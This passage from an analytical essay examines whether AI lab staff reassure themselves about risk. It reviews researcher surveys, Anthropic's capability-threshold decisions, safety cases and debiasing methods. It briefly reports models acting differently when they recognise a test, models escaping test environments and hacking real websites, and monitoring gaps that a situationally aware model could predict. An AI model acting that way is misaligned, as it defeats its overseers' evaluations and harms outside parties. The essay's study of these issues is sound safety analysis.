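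None of this shows what the average employee thinks. Frightened people have more reason to talk to a journalist, and two dozen sources could come from a small minority at companies with thousands of staff. But these sources do show that not everyone who builds AI has talked themselves into feeling safe.

### What surveys can add

A survey could reach the employees who don't resign or call reporters. The best-known figure comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them answered a question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and that their median answer was 5%. AI Impacts worded the question slightly differently for different people, and the medians were all 5% or 10%, according to its *FAQ*.

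Later surveys have asked other questions. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues let researchers name their own greatest worry for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates over several rounds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers AI experts, the general public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of prediction).

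| Survey | Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, mid-2024 | 3,718 AI researchers | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3% existential risk, 4% alignment and control |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, late 2025 | 272 AI experts | Chance that each of 24 risks causes a catastrophe by 2030, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Above 10% for 18 of the 24 |
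| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | AI experts | Chance by 2100 that AI causes a catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity within five years | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | AI experts, superforecasters, public | Chance by 2050 that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Medians 62%, 70% and 35% |

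Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the wording. A loss of $100 billion counts as a catastrophe in the Delphi study, but at the current rate, people report that much in cybercrime losses to the FBI about every five years. Killing a tenth of humanity would mean some 800 million deaths. The 3% in O'Donovan's survey isn't a probability. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of extinction might still name fake news as her greatest worry because she thinks it is certain to happen.

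Whether the public or the experts seem more worried depends on the question. The public thinks a serious AI accident is much less likely than experts do. But O'Donovan and colleagues found that only 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in another survey. Most of that difference seems to come from researchers being more hopeful about the benefits, because both groups chose the same top three harms: disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime.

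Survey results also depend on who is asked. When organizers of a Harvard event on AI risk put a version of the AI Impacts question to their audience, the median answer was around 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. This is presumably because people who choose to attend such an event tend to be more worried about AI already.

Comparisons between companies and universities give no clear answer. Researchers at companies were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, which could reflect either self-reassurance or greater knowledge. Yet the share who named existential risk as their greatest worry was the same in industry and academia, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed, from 1 to 5,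 that people overstate catastrophic risks. Industry staff averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. Fewer than 20 respondents worked in industry, so the small gap between them and the academics could easily be due to chance.

"Industry" includes engineers at thousands of companies that have never trained a frontier model, and none of these surveys reports the answers of frontier lab staff separately. Field and colleagues did report them separately in their study of 25 interviews. The lab researchers took automated AI research and its dangers more seriously than the academics did. They said their leaders encouraged them to discuss it, while the academics feared that colleagues would think them cranks. But this was a small and willing group, as 157 of the 182 people invited didn't take part, and the published results don't include probabilities of catastrophe.

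AIWI, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies, is running an anonymous survey open only to employees of six large AI developers and plans to publish a report. The results may help answer this question, but they won't compare companies, so they can't be used to test Coxon's contrast between OpenAI and Anthropic. Worried employees may also be the most likely to respond to a survey from a whistleblower group.

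People may give low estimates of the danger because they have never come across the arguments for high ones, rather than to reassure themselves. Field found some support for this. Sixty-three percent of the experts in his study had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival, or had only heard the name. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning ways of supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought we could always just turn off an AI that misbehaved, compared with 41% of the rest.

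But unfamiliarity doesn't explain much. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated at only −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the differences between people. Part of that correlation probably exists because worried people read more about safety, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship program. Field also had people read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology, and then asked for their views again. Their views barely changed, although a short passage is a weak test. Unfamiliarity seems even less likely to explain the views of lab staff. Field's later interviewees at the labs discussed these arguments regularly at work, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that nearly all the leaders had heard the arguments before they founded their companies.

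### Worry can be motivated too

Every motive that might lower an estimate of the danger has a counterpart that might raise it. People who research AI catastrophe depend on donors who think catastrophe is likely. Yudkowsky and Soares have spent years warning about it and have a book to sell. AI companies might also gain from high estimates, because a technology that could end the world sounds like a powerful product. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people saw Hubinger's post, which came a few weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, as either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing".

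Selection can fill a survey with pessimists just as it can fill a company with optimists, and critics have made this complaint about surveys of AI risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that the AI Impacts survey may have leaned towards alarm, and O'Donovan and colleagues object that its organizers focus on existential risk. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out that people who think advanced AI is far away are unlikely to attend a "summit on existential security", the event its respondents came from.

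Expressing concern about AI safety can raise or lower a person's status, depending on the audience. Sun told 80,000 Hours that "doomer" is a damaging insult among startup founders and investors, whereas technical researchers respect people who work on AI safety. An ambitious person could therefore gain by voicing concern at a lab and dismissing it among investors. Sun also thinks that some executives who care little about safety pretend to care, because the best researchers wouldn't join them otherwise.

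Executives' words are hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) records that Altman urged senators to require licenses for AI in 2023, but by 2025 told them that requiring government approval would be "disastrous". He might have become more optimistic, or might have been addressing a different government with more to lose. By late 2026 he was praising his chief scientist's proposal for limits on AI development.

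The marketing theory can explain why a chief executive warns investors that his product is immensely powerful, but it doesn't explain well why employees complain anonymously that the chief executive is out of touch, or why a researcher resigns and urges his colleagues to consider doing the same. It also doesn't explain why leading figures were giving such warnings years before there were any shares to sell.

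Proving that people at AI labs are biased would not settle how dangerous AI is. Suppose a lab employee would call a model safe nine times in ten whether or not it was. Her assurance would be worthless, but it wouldn't be evidence that the model was dangerous. A listener who learned of her bias should ignore her assurance and rely on the test results. The same goes for a campaigner who would predict doom whatever the facts. Yudkowsky and Soares's psychological argument can therefore give readers a reason to discount Amodei's 25% risk estimate, but only their technical arguments could show that the right number is higher.

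### Which forecasts could be scored

Waiting to see who was right does little to settle a dispute between optimists and pessimists about catastrophe. If one person puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 1% and another at 10%, and the century passes safely, the first gave that outcome 99% and the second gave it 90%. The result favors the optimist by a factor of only 1.1. If the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to compare the forecasts.

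Forecasters' records on easier questions have not so far shown whose estimates of long-term disasters to trust. In 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters made predictions on a set of 172 questions, 38 of which now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports almost no correlation between people's accuracy on those 38 questions and how likely they thought various long-term disasters were.

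Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Specialists had given this a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Underestimating progress could lead people to underestimate the danger even if they aren't looking for reassurance, because faster progress leaves less time to make the technology safe. The specialists' higher expectations made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on clean energy. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, superforecasters predicted $4.50, and it cost $7.50. People who know a technology well may tend to expect a lot of it, which would make their forecasts more accurate when it advances quickly.

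Some current forecasts can soon be checked against outcomes. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert expected Americans to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025. Experts also saw a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would block the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. Scoring such forecasts requires careful definitions. Days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count as blocking an initial release because the models were already out.

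Forecasts by lab staff about their own models would be more useful for judging the labs. Marks noted that models from more than one developer had recently hacked their way out of secure test environments and into real companies. If employees had written down the chance of this a year earlier, anyone could now compare their estimates with what happened. If there were far more incidents than they predicted, that would suggest optimism bias. If the staff who were most afraid also gave the lowest estimates, that would be some evidence of self-reassurance.

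## Where could reassurance enter an AI lab's safety decisions?

AI labs rarely publish forecasts that anyone could score, but they do publish judgments about how dangerous their own models are. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a new model that Anthropic released in two forms on November 9, 2026. Anyone could use Fable 5.2, while Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards, was for approved organizations. Before the release, Anthropic had to decide whether the model had crossed any capability threshold, a predefined level of dangerous ability at which a lab promises stronger safeguards. One threshold, CB-2, concerns whether a well-resourced team could use a model in place of the rare experts needed to create a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it.

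That decision depended on several smaller ones. Somebody had to word the threshold, choose the tests, interpret the scores and judge whether the safeguards would work. A careful person could have decided each of these either way, like the engineer with her lagging trace, so a wish for a safe answer could have influenced the choice. Outsiders can identify these decisions and read the reasons Anthropic gave, but they can't see what anyone there wanted to believe.

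### Wording the threshold

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues argue in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) that developers should derive their thresholds from a risk tolerance, a stated level of risk that they commit not to exceed. American aviation regulators, for example, accept less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. An AI developer might accept at most a 10% chance per year that its model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It could then work out how strong the safeguards must be for a model of a given ability. But Campos and colleagues found no AI developer that had explicitly set such a tolerance. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a threshold is too lenient.

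Small differences in wording can also change a threshold a lot. Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and early in 2026 the company described it as compressing two years of progress into one. In a log of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that it meant doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve, but that readers could also take the phrase to mean doubling the productivity of researchers.

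A rough calculation by Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how far apart those two readings are. Capabilities depend on better methods and on computing power. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve about two to three times as fast for capabilities to improve twice as fast. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments, and if these matter equally, then

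pace of discovery ∝ √(labor × computing power).

With computing power fixed, doubling or tripling the pace of discovery takes four to nine times as much labor. A lab whose researchers had become twice as productive would speed up discovery only about 1.4 times. It would have crossed the threshold if the threshold refers to researchers' productivity, but would be far short of it if the threshold refers to the pace of discovery. Anthropic said its clarification did not significantly change the policy.

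### Deciding how hard to test

A model gets the same low score whether it lacks the ability being tested or its testers gave it too little time or poor instructions. In a 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and said the delay had improved the tests. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

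*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* raises a similar concern about a model that Anthropic released in September 2026. In a task on designing RNA sequences, the model could use a million tokens (fragments of text), which would cost a customer about $50. Human participants had two to three hours, which would cost several hundred dollars at Anthropic's rates of pay. The reviewers estimated that people had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may have understated what the model could do. They also thought that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the evaluations that relied on human judgment, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. They still agreed that the model had probably not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

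Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, warn that confirmation bias could lead developers to test a model's hacking ability on tasks that are less likely to reveal it. They had not observed this happening.

### Reading an ambiguous result

To test Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had people use it on difficult scientific problems. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card, a document Anthropic publishes with each release. Of 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also cited barely relevant research and overestimated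 how original its ideas were.

People could emphasize either the 15 days or the 3 out of 10, depending on whether they were inclined to worry or to release the model. Mowshowitz, an AI commentator who has reviewed many system cards, agreed that the model hadn't crossed CB-2 but wanted to know what higher number would have counted as crossing it. He described Anthropic's method as collecting data and then going by "vibes," although he thinks it usually leads to good decisions. He also doubted that it would catch a sudden jump in ability before the model was released.

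Vaughan's normalization of deviance could take hold during a long run of small increases that no disaster follows. If it had, Anthropic's statements should have become more relaxed. Instead, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, published in June, described the CB-2 decision as much less clear than for previous models, and the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reached the same conclusion in September with some uncertainty.

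Anthropic (2026) had described the underlying problem in February as a "zone of ambiguity." Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it had supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Anthropic said it had applied the stronger safeguards in such cases without waiting for certainty. In June, according to *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, it also added protections related to CB-2 even though it judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold. At NASA, by contrast, engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe before managers would act.

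A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses the automated audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity linked its recognition that it was being tested to a real choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema found little or no estimate of how much this recognition changed the model's behavior, or in which direction, so readers can't tell how far to discount the good behavior in those audits.

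### Assuming that safeguards will hold

A lab can release a model with dangerous abilities if it expects its safeguards to prevent misuse. Its estimate of the remaining risk is then valid only if the safeguards are switched on. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for its contractors' conversations for eleven months (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Even a perfect test of the filters would not have measured the risk from those conversations. An ordinary oversight could explain the lapse as easily as wishful thinking could.

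Anthropic's monitoring also had gaps. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. The second stage of its system for monitoring internal use cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the genuine alarms.

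Other safeguards depend on what people will do under pressure. One argument that Barrett and colleagues examine is based on the assumption that a developer would take its model offline within a day of learning that it was no longer safe. A drill can test whether staff know how to do this, but not whether executives would give up the revenue.

### How small adjustments multiply

The following numbers are invented to illustrate how a slight bias could change an overall estimate. Suppose that a catastrophe requires five steps: someone decides to make a weapon, gets past the safeguards, receives useful help from the model, obtains the materials and makes the weapon work. If each step has a 40% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the catastrophe is

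0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 ≈ 0.01,

or about 1%. If an analyst shades each step down to 20%, the answer falls to about 0.03%, thirty-two times lower. Yet no single judgment looks unreasonable, because the evidence about any one step is probably too thin to show that 20% is wrong and 40% is right.

The same arithmetic magnifies excessive worry. Raising every step to 60% gives almost 8%. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If the analyst halves two of the original estimates and doubles two others, the answer is still about 1%. The danger comes from errors that all go in the same direction. Self-reassurance could cause such errors, but so could a shared misconception about how hard weapons are to make.

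Campos and colleagues recommend breaking scenarios into steps and estimating each one, as engineers do for nuclear plants. This lets a critic see which number to dispute, but it covers only the scenarios people have thought of. Mowshowitz makes this objection to Anthropic's list of eight ways a model could cause a catastrophe by acting against its developers' intentions, since ruling out those eight doesn't rule out others.

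### Building a case for safety

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For an AI model, developers might argue that it lacks the ability to cause harm, that their controls would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to try.

Barrett and colleagues call building a safety case an example of motivated reasoning, because developers writing one for their own model may be trying to show that the model is safe instead of finding out whether it is. The assignment alone could create this motive, even if the developers are neither afraid nor greedy. Barrett and colleagues compare the developers to a defense lawyer, whose one-sidedness does no harm as long as a prosecutor argues the other side, so they want critics inside and outside the company to look for flaws.

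They also calculated how much confidence a safety case requires in each of its parts. Their example was a fragment of an argument about hacking, with seven components that all had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion would be only about 70%. Few people could reliably tell 95% from 99.3% when judging whether executives would shut down a product, so a slightly hopeful writer could make a weak case look strong. The calculation assumes that the components are independent, and a case with several separate arguments for the same claim might justify more confidence.

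The best-known example of a failed safety case is the one BAE Systems prepared for the Royal Air Force's fleet of Nimrod aircraft. Soon after, in September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in midair, and all 14 people aboard died. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Producing the safety case had become a paperwork exercise, and BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified." Haddon-Cave concluded that competent work would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. Knowing how the flight ended may have made the danger look more obvious to him, but so many unresolved hazards would have been a bad sign even before the fire.

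The people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case seem to have been complacent rather than frightened. They had misread a long run of safe flights, as NASA's managers had with the shuttle. AI labs also rely on their past records, though these are much shorter. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden faults in its current models' aims are unlikely, partly because its earlier models didn't seem to have any. This evidence is relevant, but it weakens as new models differ more from old ones. The report lists the possibility of sudden changes among the limitations of its assessment.

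### Changing the rule

A lab that finds a rule too strict can rewrite it. Anthropic did so on a large scale in February 2026, with version 3.0 of its safety policy. It said the old version might require safeguards for future models that no company could provide alone, such as security against hackers working for the most capable governments. It also said that thresholds had proved more ambiguous than expected and that governments had been slow to act. Anthropic said it could have defined the future safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Instead, it separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it recommended for the whole industry. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, some of those recommendations had previously been Anthropic's own commitments.

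In May, Anthropic also revised its threshold for novel weapons, saying the new version would better track the threat it was worried about. Mowshowitz objected that the new wording considers only whether a model can replace scarce human experts. He thought this was a reasonable main scenario but worried about ignoring others. He would like labs to honor thresholds even when crossing one seems harmless, because "you should expect rationalizations to occur as you rush to make releases." He still thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's release decisions so far look good.

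In an earlier revision, effective May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that its stricter security standard had to guard against. It called the revision minor and activated the stricter safeguards the same month. The timing is consistent with relaxing a rule because it had become inconvenient, but people also tend to discover which parts of a standard are unworkable when they have to apply it.

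The most disputed judgment of 2026 was about the threshold for speeding up AI research. In February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but acknowledged that ruling out a crossing required assessments "more subjective than we would like." It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Anthropic also argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, did not think Anthropic had adequately supported this conclusion, as it explained in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

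By November the two were closer on the danger but still disagreed about whether the threshold had been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A separate METR investigation found that capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace continued. Cotra, who works at METR but not on that investigation, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Much of the evidence is confidential, so outsiders can't check her conclusion or Anthropic's.

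On November 9, Anthropic said that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic should have concluded that the model met the threshold too. METR (2026) had examined an early version of Mythos 5.2 in September and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but that is a much higher bar than doubling the pace of progress.

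METR thought Anthropic might have crossed the line by July, four months before the company said so, which could be a sign of self-reassurance. But Anthropic didn't wait for conclusive evidence from a finished model, and its announcement invited more scrutiny.

### Bad news that Anthropic published about itself

If people at Anthropic were mainly reassuring themselves, they would likely be reluctant to look for faults in their own models or slow to accept them. Several of the company's disclosures in 2026 are evidence against this. Anthropic itself revealed the lapse in its biology filters, and in August it raised its estimate of the risk from models acting against their developers' intentions from "very low" to "low." It also acknowledged that its monitoring misses some internal use, and that a model with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict these gaps.

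These disclosures are good evidence that some people at Anthropic look for bad news and can get it published, but weaker evidence about how the company weighs that news when deciding what to build. Mowshowitz was at first skeptical of Anthropic's risk reports but came to value them because the company had revealed alarming information that it didn't have to disclose. He also found places in the August report where Anthropic seemed to concede his objections without changing its conclusions. He had expected stronger arguments that the risk from misbehaving models was low, so reading the report left him slightly less confident that it was.

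## Which methods of judging risk reduce the bias?

Psychologists, transport planners and forecasters have devised ways to correct biased judgments, which a team interpreting an ambiguous test can borrow. Most trials of these methods measured overconfidence in people with nothing to fear, so a method that did well may still fail when people badly want to hear that something is safe. Trying harder probably won't be enough, since a bigger prize helped Engelmann's volunteers only when it led them to gather better evidence.

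### Considering the opposite

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared two instructions for reading evidence fairly. Earlier research had shown that supporters and opponents of the death penalty both grew more convinced of their views after reading the same two studies, one on each side, because each group found fault mainly with the study it disliked. The researchers told some people to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and told others to keep asking whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

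The second instruction reduced the bias more, both in the death penalty experiment and in a parallel one on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. The two experiments by Lord and colleagues had only 150 participants in total. Because people tend to care about the death penalty, the first experiment is evidence about beliefs they wanted to keep, though those beliefs probably weren't calming anyone's fear.

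The engineer with the lagging valve could ask herself the same question. If the trace had shown no lag, would she have suspected that a faulty sensor had missed a slow valve? If not, she is holding bad news to a stricter standard than good news.

The method also works on experts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that car experts who listed arguments against a suggested price were less influenced by it when they valued the car, although they had no obvious reason to want a particular answer. Asking for two or three good objections is probably better than asking for ten, because asking for too many can backfire. In a 2002 study by Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, people who had to think of ten ways an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that it had been inevitable, apparently because they found the task so hard.

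### Imagining that the project has failed

In a premortem, a team imagines that its project has already failed and explains why. Gary Klein, the psychologist who popularized the method, wanted to make it safe for people with doubts to voice them during planning (*Performing a Project Premortem*, 2007). The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly, and everyone privately writes down every reason they can think of. They take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, who later uses the list to strengthen the plan.

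A 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an outcome when they imagined that it had already happened. Klein cited the study as showing that people correctly identify 30% more reasons, but Collins points out in *The premortem* that it did not assess the quality of the reasons. More reasons for failure don't necessarily lead to a better estimate of how likely failure is.

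Later studies mostly measured confidence. Collins describes a 2010 experiment, coauthored by Klein, in which 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons did. But when the students then suggested improvements, confidence rebounded most in the premortem group, so part of the effect may disappear once a team has written down its fixes. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) tested 53 students on a plan for changing passwords after a security breach and also found a large drop in confidence, of 0.81 standard deviations. In its second experiment, with 43 students, groups did no better than individuals.

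The best evidence that a premortem finds real dangers comes from an experiment with 101 experienced program managers and engineers. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real project, so the researchers knew which serious risks its managers had missed. A panel of senior faculty scored the lists. According to Collins, the premortem teams found more risks that were both original and plausible than the brainstorming teams did, and were better at finding those the real managers had missed. Gallop, in *How to Catch a Black Swan*, reports that the premortem did better in three of the study's hypothesis tests. These results are encouraging, but the experiment had only about 20 teams, and none of the participants had spent years working on the torpedo.

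EFCOG, a group of contractors that run facilities for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 real premortems from almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site. It concluded that premortems brought out risks far better, but it was recommending the method as a best practice, and its review had no randomly chosen comparison group.

Premortems work less well for people who have a stake in the result. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, had 2,345 people predict basketball playoffs, fantasy football results, their progress towards a health goal or their scores on word puzzles. Most could earn money from the outcome. Premortems lowered their confidence, especially compared with imagining success, but also made them more likely to blame the imagined failure on things they couldn't control, such as luck or the weather. People who did a premortem did no more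 to improve their results than the other participants did.

At an AI lab, a premortem might therefore produce many reasons for failure like "a rival released first" and few like "we misread the test." A leader could require everyone to name at least one mistake of their own, although Gandhi and colleagues didn't test this. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were already too confident.

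### Appointed and sincere dissenters

A devil's advocate is someone a group appoints to argue against its preferred option. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that this works as well as real disagreement, and describes her two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation to award in an injury case. The participants all favored low awards. Each saw messages that the researchers had written in advance, and in some groups one of the supposed members argued for a high award. Some participants believed this person was sincere, while others read the same arguments knowing that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

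People who faced the sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides about equally. Those who faced the devil's advocate thought of more arguments for the position they already held. In the second experiment, on a management problem, Nemeth also tried an advocate who was known to believe what she was arguing. People produced no more solutions with her than with the other advocates. Only the sincere dissenter led to more solutions and more creative ones. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone who is playing a part because they can't change her mind.

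Neither experiment measured whether people reached the right answer, but Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) did in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*. They asked three-person groups to pick the best of four job candidates and gave each member different information, so that groups had to combine what they knew to identify the best one. The right candidate was chosen by 2 of 28 groups (7%) when all three members first preferred the same wrong candidate, 12 of 46 (26%) when members disagreed but were all wrong, and 26 of 42 (62%) when members disagreed and one was right from the start. Groups that disagreed also talked for about 26 minutes, compared with 15 for groups that agreed. So dissent can help even when the dissenter is mistaken, because it keeps people talking.

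*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports that, in an experiment with 201 employees and managers, real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from seeking only information that supported their favorite option.

An appointed critic may still be better than none. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review by Schwenk that found people made better judgments after hearing a devil's advocate than without one. But a lab that has a sincere skeptic should consult her before appointing a devil's advocate, and Mills's reporting on worried employees suggests that skeptics aren't hard to find. Whether sincere dissent counteracts a shared fear is unknown, because the participants in these experiments had nothing to fear.

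### Explaining oneself to a stranger

People who expect to justify a judgment sometimes think harder about it. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and concluded that this is most likely when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know, and when that audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask. Tetlock told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment.

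Accountability can fail to reduce bias in two situations. *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* describes how people who know what their audience thinks tend to shift towards its view, and how people who have already committed themselves to a position put their effort into defending it. An analyst who must explain to an eager chief executive why she has already called a model safe faces both problems.

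In *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues tested whether accountability changes how people grade their own work, a judgment they want to be favorable. Seventy-seven students wrote a short essay on whether the United States should explore Mars, then graded it themselves. Some expected to defend their grades to a graduate student with expertise in writing, while the others believed their grades would stay anonymous. On a nine-step scale, the accountable students gave themselves an average of 6.31 and the anonymous ones 6.82. Further experiments suggested that people who could be identified expected to be evaluated and so thought more about their weaknesses.

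This is one of the few direct tests on a flattering belief, but the effect was only half a step and barely reached statistical significance. The motive was also pride rather than fear. Nobody graded the essays independently in this comparison, so the humbler students may not have been more accurate. A 1987 study by Tetlock and Kim offers better evidence on accuracy. People who were held accountable predicted others' answers to a personality test more accurately and with more realistic confidence, though they had no reason to prefer one answer over another.

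Accountability can also make judgment worse. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, gave some of their 160 students one useful fact about another student, such as that he studied 31 hours a week, and asked them to predict his grades. Others also learned irrelevant details, such as how often he played tennis. These details made predictions less extreme, especially when students expected to justify their predictions, because they tried to use all the information they had. An accountable safety team might similarly give one alarming result too little weight when it comes with many uninformative tests.

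What people are held accountable for also matters. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) compares judging intelligence analysts by their reasoning with judging them by their accuracy. Rewarding accuracy can punish people for bad luck, while rewarding good procedure can turn it into a formality, as happened with the Nimrod's safety case. A lab can hardly judge staff by outcomes when catastrophes are rare, but it can check their smaller predictions along the way.

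### Starting from the record

Taking the outside view means estimating a risk from the record of similar projects instead of from the details of one's own. In an experiment by Buehler and his colleagues, students predicted when they would finish an assignment. Those who only recalled how earlier assignments had gone were still too optimistic, but those who also had to connect that record to the new assignment were not.

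The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned this idea into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. A planner chooses a class of similar past projects, finds out how far their costs exceeded the estimates, and adjusts the new estimate to match. In 2004 Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI calculated adjustments for Britain's Department for Transport. They found that planners would need to add 40% to a rail project's estimate to have an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% to have an 80% chance.

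An early application was a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added an allowance for surprises, making £320 million. Adding 57% to the basic cost instead gave

£255 million × 1.57 ≈ £400 million.

The city never built the full line. In 2014 it opened a tram that covers most of the proposed route, as part of a different scheme that it had cut short. The tram cost £776 million, against £545 million of agreed funding. Because the schemes differed, that overrun isn't a clean test of the forecast.

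The UK Treasury has told planners since 2003 to adjust for optimism, based on the engineering firm Mott MacDonald's review of 50 large public projects. The upper adjustment to capital costs is 24% for ordinary buildings, 66% for unusual civil engineering and 200% for projects that develop new equipment. Planners can reduce the adjustment if they show that they have managed the causes of overruns, which is sensible, but they could be too optimistic about how well they have done so.

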